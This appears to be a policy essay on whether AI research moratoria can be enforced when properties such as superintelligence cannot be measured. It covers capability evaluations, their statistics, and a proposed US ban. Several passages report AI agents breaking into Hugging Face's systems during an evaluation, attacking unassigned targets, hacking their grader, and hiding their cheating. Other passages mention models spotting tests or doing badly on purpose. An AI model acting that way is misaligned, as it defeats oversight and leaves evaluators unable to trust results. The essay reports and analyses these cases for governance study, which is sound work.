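# Can a research moratorium work when the prohibited property cannot be measured?

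## What a research moratorium is, and how a property can escape measurement

A research moratorium is a temporary halt to a stated kind of research. It ends on a set date, or when someone has shown that a stated condition holds. In 1974, for example, a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). Researchers held off until a conference early the next year recommended safety rules. From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza and two dangerous coronaviruses spread more easily or cause worse disease.

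Since 2023 a growing number of people have wanted something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, gathered more than 50,000 signatures for an open letter that the AI Safety Newsletter described as a call for a moratorium on superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks.

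The AI proposals concern properties that nobody has an agreed way to test for, such as whether a line of research leads to superintelligence or whether a computer system is conscious. The biologists of 1974 mostly avoided this difficulty, because a biologist can usually tell whether an experiment joins DNA from two organisms. It is far from obvious that people can follow, enforce and eventually lift a rule against something they cannot measure.

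### Moratoria and their neighbours

Unlike a permanent ban, a moratorium is meant to end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI capability until development can go ahead without risks such as human extinction. This is formally a moratorium, but it would be a permanent ban in practice if nobody could ever show that the risks had gone. Whether the treaty works as a moratorium or a ban therefore depends partly on whether anyone can measure safety.

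A funding halt withdraws money but does not prohibit the research. The American pause of 2014 restricted researchers who depended on federal grants but did not legally bind privately funded laboratories. Companies pay for most work on the largest AI models out of revenue and investment, so a similar pause would have little effect on it.

A licensing rule allows a project to go ahead once an authority has approved it, which is how British law treats research on human embryos. A moratorium prohibits every project it covers. The word "pause" can blur this distinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supports making an individual company pause training if it cannot pass safety requirements, until it can, which is closer to licensing than to a moratorium.

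Another term, "pacing", has dominated the argument in 2026. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, define it as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Pacing sounds milder than a moratorium, and may well be, but someone still has to be able to tell when a model has passed the specified level.

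Whoever drafts a moratorium has to settle which activities it covers (its scope), who rules on unclear cases, why people will comply, and how it ends. At a conference panel in November 2026, for example, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. According to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, he would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and would let companies keep selling access to their existing models. This scope is fairly clear for typical cases, but somebody would still have to rule on a protein model built on top of a large general-purpose one. Another panellist, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak, objected that enforcing compliance would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". An indefinite pause also has no end date, so its end would have to depend on a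 condition or a political decision.

A moratorium on a property that nobody can measure has four problems. Drafters cannot define the property precisely, and referees have no measurement to settle unclear cases. People who break the rule can plausibly deny it. When the moratorium is due to end, nobody can show that the danger has passed.

### The terms of the AI debate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers produce such a model in a training run, in which large numbers of specialised chips adjust the model's internal values over weeks or months. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations by a computer. The total for a frontier model exceeds 10²⁵. A developer can estimate that total before the run starts, which makes it attractive to people writing rules.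 But it is only a proxy, a countable quantity that a rule limits in place of the property itself, and two models trained with the same number of FLOP can differ a good deal in what they can do.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that people wrongly treat this as either happening or not. In a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he describes a spectrum. It runs from AI models writing code for filtering data, as they have for years, to a model building its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei wants a principled line between these extremes, and for now suggests a waiting period before a new model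 may help to improve later ones. Without such a line, a rule against "recursive self-improvement" could cover almost nothing or much of the ordinary programming at an AI company.

### Six ways to be unmeasurable

"It cannot be measured" covers several different problems, and they call for different remedies.

- Nobody agrees what the property is. Consciousness is the obvious example: rival theories disagree about what it consists in, and therefore about which systems have it. A better instrument would not help. Rule-makers have to adopt a working definition that many experts will reject, or limit something else.
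- The property has a definition but no test. One Google DeepMind employee, whose comment Mowshowitz reproduces, wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Here research into testing is the remedy, and a halt might buy time for it.
- The test shows only a minimum. A model that fails a hacking task today may succeed tomorrow with better instructions or more attempts. The effort that goes into drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and a low score may reflect too little of it. Testers can try harder, and rule-makers can leave a safety margin.
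- The test can be gamed. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. As Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, they also tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. Running the same test more often would not fix that. The tests need better protection, and testers need evidence from outside them.
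- The property appears only after the work is done. A virologist may learn that an altered virus spreads more easily only by making it. A referee then has to rule on a forecast, before the experiment.
- The property is detectable only above some size. Seismometers pick up a large underground nuclear explosion easily, while a very small one can get lost among natural tremors. Negotiators can set the legal limit where the instruments work, or pay for better instruments and inspections.

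Superintelligence has most of these problems at once. Its definitions differ, and none comes with an accepted test. Existing capability tests show the minimum a model can do, and a capable model might manipulate its results. Developers also learn much of what a model can do only after training it. Better evaluations would therefore solve less than they first appear to, because fixing one of these problems leaves the rest in place.

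Whatever the source of the trouble, the people applying the rule will make mistakes of two kinds. A false positive stops a project that lacks the prohibited property. A false negative allows one that has it. Making a rule stricter normally buys fewer false negatives with more false positives, and a little arithmetic shows why the test matters so much. Suppose an official thinks a project has the prohibited property with probability *p*. Call the harm from allowing a project that has it *H*, and the benefit lost by stopping a project that lacks it *B*. Stopping is the better bet when

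*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If *H* equals *B*, the official should stop projects that are more likely than not to have the property. If *H* is 99 times *B*, a chance above 1% is enough to stop one. A good test moves *p* close to zero or one, so people with different views of the harms and benefits will mostly agree on what to do. Without a test, *p* stays in between and people will disagree about its value too, so their decision depends heavily on how bad they think the worst outcome would be.

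### The dispute of 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement addressed to the US government. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the programmer Simon Willison later quoted a figure of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An early count that Mowshowitz passes on found that about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed, ranging from nearly 10% at Anthropic to about 2% at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies.

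The signatories argue that AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society may need more time, but competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore asked Washington to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, a distinction that Stan stresses and that critics often missed. Their request is also an admission from inside the industry that the tools a slowdown would need do not exist. The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*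 (2026).

People who agreed that the tools should exist still disagreed about using them. In September Amodei argued for slowing AI development because AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face break-in showed what a more capable group of misbehaving agents might do. He said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety research. But he also said that pacing does not mean halting, and in his November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

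The AI Futures Project wants to go much further. In the group's reply to that essay, Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The argument is that a domestic slowdown cannot be enough if making the risk very small takes many years and the American lead over China is much shorter. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the group would want development to resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing the race. China's public position in September was not encouraging. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson accused American organisations of "fearmongering" and that China had no plans to slow its own development. Neither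 side can know in advance whether an actual American pause would change that.

Other critics doubt that a pause has a clear purpose. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders demanded an immediate halt and a ban on superintelligence, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked, "Pause to do what?" Amodei had the same objection to the 2023 pause proposals, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He thinks the objection no longer applies to today's models. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) raises a suspicion about motives, pointing out that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars already coming in if its competitors had to stop as well.

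Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, rejects even the slowdown. At an October event in Seoul, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that it improves gradually across many fields, so a system able to dominate people will not suddenly appear (Park Ji-eun, 2026). He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the recent incidents were "totally preventable" and came from badly designed test environments, in which the agents did what people had asked. Amodei's account of the Hugging Face case contradicts that last point. Citing an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group, he writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Better containment might still have prevented the break-in, so LeCun could be right that it was preventable even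 if he is wrong about how the agents behaved.

The sharpest disagreement is over measurement. In June, Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a worldwide ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan replied in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) that no test separates current AI from superintelligence, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that does not. An effective ban would therefore have to stop all related research and take today's frontier models off the market, which he considers a decisive objection. The mathematician Olle Häggström starts from a similar uncertainty but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog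 near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He says the driver has to stop, because slowing to 50 does not remove the danger.

In the inequality above, Kaplan thinks *H* is largely science fiction and *B* includes safer roads and new medicines, while Häggström thinks *H* is the death of everyone. A test for superintelligence would not settle this disagreement, but it would make the disagreement matter less, because Kaplan's harmless projects could continue and developers would know where the danger Häggström fears begins.

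## What tests can show about an AI system's capabilities

Kaplan is right that nobody has a test for superintelligence. But companies, nonprofits and government institutes constantly test AI models for other properties. Some of the results are hard to dispute, while others are so uncertain that they are almost useless to a lawmaker. How certain a result is depends largely on the property tested and on whether the model passed or failed.

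### From a task to a score

A capability evaluation starts with a task and a way to score it. A tester might give a model the code of a real program with a known bug, and count the attempt as a success if the repaired program passes automatic checks. Software around the model lets it run commands, read the results and try again. The tester chooses the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the time limit for each, then repeats the exercise on other tasks and reports the share the model solved.

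These choices make up the elicitation, and they can change the score a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has a test called The Last Ones, in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI reports the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens (chunks of text that a model reads and writes) used, up to 100 million. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. It finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, and was the first model to do so. If its true success rate was 3 in 10, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of never seeing it finish.

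A tester learns much more from a success than from a failure. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, unless somebody leaked the solution or the model tricked the scoring. A failure may mean that the task is too hard, but it may also mean that the budget was too small, a tool did not work, the model refused, or it did badly on purpose. Recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their behaviour from tests of their abilities, according to METR's *Notes*.

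A rule that stops a project once its model can do something relies on stronger evidence than a rule that lets the project continue as long as the model cannot. A model's failure on a test is far weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than a success is that it has one.

### What a hundred failures prove

Suppose a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Statisticians usually ask which values of *p* would make that chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.03, so 100 failures are compatible with a model that succeeds about once in 33 attempts. For *n* failures, the answer is close to 3/*n*. This approximation, known as the "rule of three", works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

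For some purposes 3% is low enough to ignore. But it is easy to run a model many times, and at that rate 1,000 runs would produce about 30 successes. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures.

Even that limit holds only if the attempts are independent. If a faulty tool spoiled one attempt, it probably spoiled all of them, and the hundred failures provide little more evidence than one. The limit also applies only to the elicitation the tester used, not to the same model with better tools, a larger budget or some extra training. No formula can determine how much better somebody else might do with those, so testers have to use their judgment.

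The commercial evaluator Irregular runs a test called FrontierCyber, which measures whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium and 39% of Hard, while neither it nor the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved an Elite challenge. A regulator could reasonably conclude that Elite challenges were very difficult for both models in that setup, but would be mistaken to record them as something GPT-6 Astra cannot do.

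Oddly, GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best on Hard, with 17% against 14% on Easy. This may be chance, or the labels may describe what is hard for people, which differs from what is hard for models.

### Whether a score measures what it is named after

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the thing it is named after. This is a separate problem from elicitation, and even an accurate score can have a misleading name. Success on a task establishes a minimum for a model's ability at that task, but it establishes a minimum for "programming ability" or "research ability" only if the task is a good proxy for that broader ability.

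SWE-bench, a programming test, gives models real bug reports and checks whether their fixes pass the project's own tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models' scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. But METR found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing fixes it examined from recent AI agents. Reading the score as the share of a programmer's work that a model can do would therefore overestimate the model, at least without more elicitation or human feedback.

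METR's best-known measure has a similar difficulty. METR times people on a set of software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. A five-hour horizon means that the model solves about half of the tasks that take a person five hours, not that it can replace a person for that long. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

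Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error matters less for forecasts, which mostly depend on the trend, than for a legal limit, which depends on the horizon itself. If a law prohibited models with a horizon above 24 hours, an error of that size could put the real limit anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours.

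Tests also become less informative as models improve. A benchmark (a standard set of tasks) is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so a better model can hardly score higher. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example from March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and had often guessed how long those tasks would take a person.

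METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks probably test research judgement better than bug fixes do, but no automatic check can score a new evaluation design. Experts have to score it, which is slow, and they may disagree.

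Some critics think the whole approach exaggerates what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, because he estimates his horizons by converting scores from a different index. Still, gaps this large are hard to attribute entirely to his method, and they suggest that performance on tidy tasks is a poor guide to performance on messy ones.

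### One number for many tests

The index that Naam converts is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI developed partly to deal with saturation. It combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Models that have taken both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one link the two, so the scale can continue after the old benchmark has saturated.

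The formula also shows why saturation makes gains in capability hard to detect. When *α* × (*C* − *D*) rises from 0 to 1, the score goes from 50% to 73%. When it rises from 4 to 5, the same gain in capability raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, and a few badly written questions could hide the difference.

The ECI is useful for comparing models, but a score doesn't show whether a model could design a weapon or run a research project. Averaging can also hide a strength in one area. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an unreleased internal model called Model 2. On Anthropic's version of the index (AECI), Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos Preview, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts at about a month of progress. But on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses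 that Anthropic deliberately left out general skills the model did not need. A rule that limited models by index score would have treated Model 2 as a small advance, even though it was a large one in the ability that recursive self-improvement depends on.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most thorough public attempt to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR kept a team at Anthropic equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

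METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The benchmark evidence came from AECI, on which scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

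Saying "twice" also assumes that a point near the top of the index is equal to a point lower down. That equality comes from Epoch's formula. The same test results would give a different ratio on a scale that stretched or squeezed the top.

METR then guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, the range from 1.3 to 3 means that AI is adding roughly between a quarter of the old pace and one and a half times the old pace. The lower figure would be a useful productivity gain, but the higher one might justify declaring an emergency.

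METR (2026) also ran an experiment on programmers' productivity, randomly deciding whether developers could use AI on each task. Developers began to withhold tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, so its estimate of AI's benefit is likely too low. Such trials become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

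Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Publishing everything would let more people debate the estimate but would probably not make it much more precise.

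### A hardened network

In November, AISI measured something narrower and got a much clearer answer. It used a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated network of computers and services that a model tries to break into. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this one has stronger security controls and no planted route in.

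The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

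The rule of three can also be applied to successes. By the same 5% standard, twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which is still very high. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are less conclusive, since even twelve failures in twelve runs would have been compatible with a success rate as high as 22%. To show that a model's success rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 runs, all of them failures. At $168 a run, this would cost about half a million dollars for one range and one way of eliciting the model's capabilities.

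AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company with alert defenders could be much harder to break into. But once a model succeeds every time on Zero Energy, the test cannot show how much harder a network the model could break into. In April the best model completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network in 3 out of 10 attempts, and by December AISI needed a new hardest test.

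### From "has" to "cannot rule out"

AI companies' safety policies set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one is supposed to get stronger safeguards. OpenAI's highest level for hacking is called Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. No tester could properly check the first criterion, because that would mean attacking power stations and banks. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI therefore wrote that preliminary results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level.

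When early AI models failed easy tasks, that was fairly good evidence that they could not do much harder and more dangerous ones. Once a model passes all the easy tests, evaluators no longer have that evidence, but the passes do not prove that the model can do the dangerous tasks. Anthropic faced this uncertainty in May 2025, when it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon.

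Better evidence can end the uncertainty. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical outright by the time it launched the model in November, and AISI said that the Zero Energy results supported that rating for both Astra models. Repeated successes on a simulated network are persuasive because the network is similar enough to a hardened target.

No such result has settled the question for AI research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Most of its tests of autonomy had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Even if all 16 had given the same reassuring answer, up to 17% of similar staff could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. METR (2026) criticised the survey's size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed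 that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic had not shown this. It based its own conclusion on other evidence, including its own evaluations.

By August, it was too close to call whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall factor might plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya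 Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

A threshold of 2 is of little use when the people measuring would not be surprised by a value of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic and METR looked at much of the same data and could honestly put Anthropic on either side of the threshold. This leads to an awkward exchange of reports under a voluntary policy, but under a moratorium that judgment would decide whether a company had to stop work.

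A moratorium's wording determines who benefits from doubt about a model's capabilities. If the moratorium applied only to a model that *has* the prohibited property, developers could keep going until somebody proved it, and false negatives would be common. If it applied whenever developers *cannot rule out* the property, it would start much earlier. But as more tests saturate, fewer models could be cleared, and the rule would stop a growing number of harmless projects, which Häggström would accept but Kaplan would not.

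### What testers can measure in late 2026

Testers are good at measuring performance on well-defined tasks that a computer can check, as long as the tasks are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. They can usually tell which of two models is better at such tasks, and roughly how quickly the best models are improving. A rule that depended only on these measurements would be workable, though somebody would have to keep replacing the tasks.

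Tests can establish only a lower bound on dangerous abilities such as hacking. If a model succeeds, regulators can act on the result with some confidence. A failure shows only how well the model did in one setup on one day, so regulators then need a wide safety margin. It is less clear whether tests can measure how much AI speeds up AI research. There is now an estimate with a real method behind it, which is good enough to show that something has changed but too rough to use for enforcing a limit.

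Testers have only a few tasks for assessing research judgement, and experts have to mark them by hand. They still have no tests for superintelligence or consciousness, the properties named in some of the proposed bans.

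## Bans that name the property itself: superintelligence and machine consciousness

Lawmakers and philosophers have proposed banning superintelligence and machine consciousness by name, although neither can be measured. Such a ban is attractive because it applies however a system is built, so a company could not escape it by using fewer chips or inventing a new training method. But someone, possibly a jury, has to decide whether a particular system has the prohibited property.

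### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S.5493) in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, outlaw any system that shows one of six "precursor" traits, and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of AI companies support it.

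According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system could count as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Either criterion is enough, and *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) gives the example of a model that is not generally clever but can design a pathogen.

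The comparison with human performance leaves open which humans count. Suppose officials tested a model on 100 tasks, and it did better than the median adult on 85 of them, better than a typical professional on 60 and better than the world's best on 20. If superintelligence meant doing better on most tasks, the model would qualify by the first two comparisons but not the third. The choice of tasks matters too, since a list with many programming tasks would favour the model. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes a 1964 definition by the statistician I. J. Good that avoids both choices. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". But under his definition, a developer could claim to be within the law as long as one clever person was still better at one thing.

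Small changes in wording make a large difference to which systems a ban covers. The ban that Sanders and Casar outlined on 3 September in a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. According to press accounts, the bill they introduced three weeks later uses "exceeds" instead of "match or exceed" and "most" instead of "a broad range". A model that only matched people across a wide range of office work would have been illegal under the earlier wording but would probably be legal under the later one.

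The other half of the definition, the ability to destroy humanity, involves no comparison with people, but no tester could check it directly. In the blog post *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, a lawyer warns against banning whatever AI might lead to human extinction, because a rule defined by its outcome cannot take effect until the damage is done. This objection applies only partly to Sanders and Casar's ban, which covers the ability and so would not have to wait for the destruction. Prosecutors would still have to prove that ability from indirect evidence, such as simulated attacks, and experts would disagree about how much evidence was enough. The lawyer recommends setting precise thresholds, as nuclear treaties did by banning concrete precursors.

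### Six precursors

Sanders and Casar's bill also covers precursors, but defines them less concretely. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them, and using it only inside a company would count as deploying it. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and being able to modify its own functions.

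The importance of the words "could lead to" depends on how a court reads the list of six traits. If the list is exhaustive, the phrase does little more than explain why the traits are there. If the traits are examples, a prosecutor could argue for a seventh, and "could" sets no minimum probability. By the inequality in the first section, an official who stopped every project with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to superintelligence would be treating the harm as 9,999 times the benefit. Häggström might accept that ratio, but Congress would have adopted it without debating it.

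The listed traits look much easier to test than superintelligence, and hacking certainly is, but current frontier models already seem to have several of them. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into AISI's hardened network on every completed run. Since May 2025, Anthropic has been unable to rule out that its models could help with biological or chemical weapons. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Even without such incidents, any chatbot that can write a plausible lie for a character in a novel has the capacity to deceive somebody. Ganglani points out that software which automatically searches for better training settings is already a weak form of self-modification.

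The research trait is harder to judge. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cites Anthropic's statement in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A defence lawyer would argue that a system which does a quarter of a job has not automated it. A prosecutor would point to the word "capacity", and to METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It is unclear whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

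Schlangen's main objection is that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that companies use now. In their September press release, the sponsors stated that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Ganglani writes that nothing on the market meets the bill's definition of superintelligence. This does not contradict Schlangen's objection, which concerns the precursors. Ganglani's evidence is weak, though. He argues that the best models still fail tasks a competent intern can handle, but a model could fail those tasks and still beat people at most others.

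The sponsors may not mind if the ban covers current models, since they want to pause advanced AI anyway. But the pause would end once the new department was running, while the ban on precursors, as Schlangen describes it, would not. A company could then obtain the federal charter that the bill requires and still be unable to build anything as capable as the models it sells today. Stan describes a milder version, in which the sponsors' summary lists self-modification only as a warning sign. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expect some systems to have them and still be allowed to exist. A developer would want to know whether self-modification was a crime or only a warning sign.

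### Recklessness and the sponsors' reasons

Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company that breaks it, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, acting recklessly usually means knowing of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and going ahead anyway.

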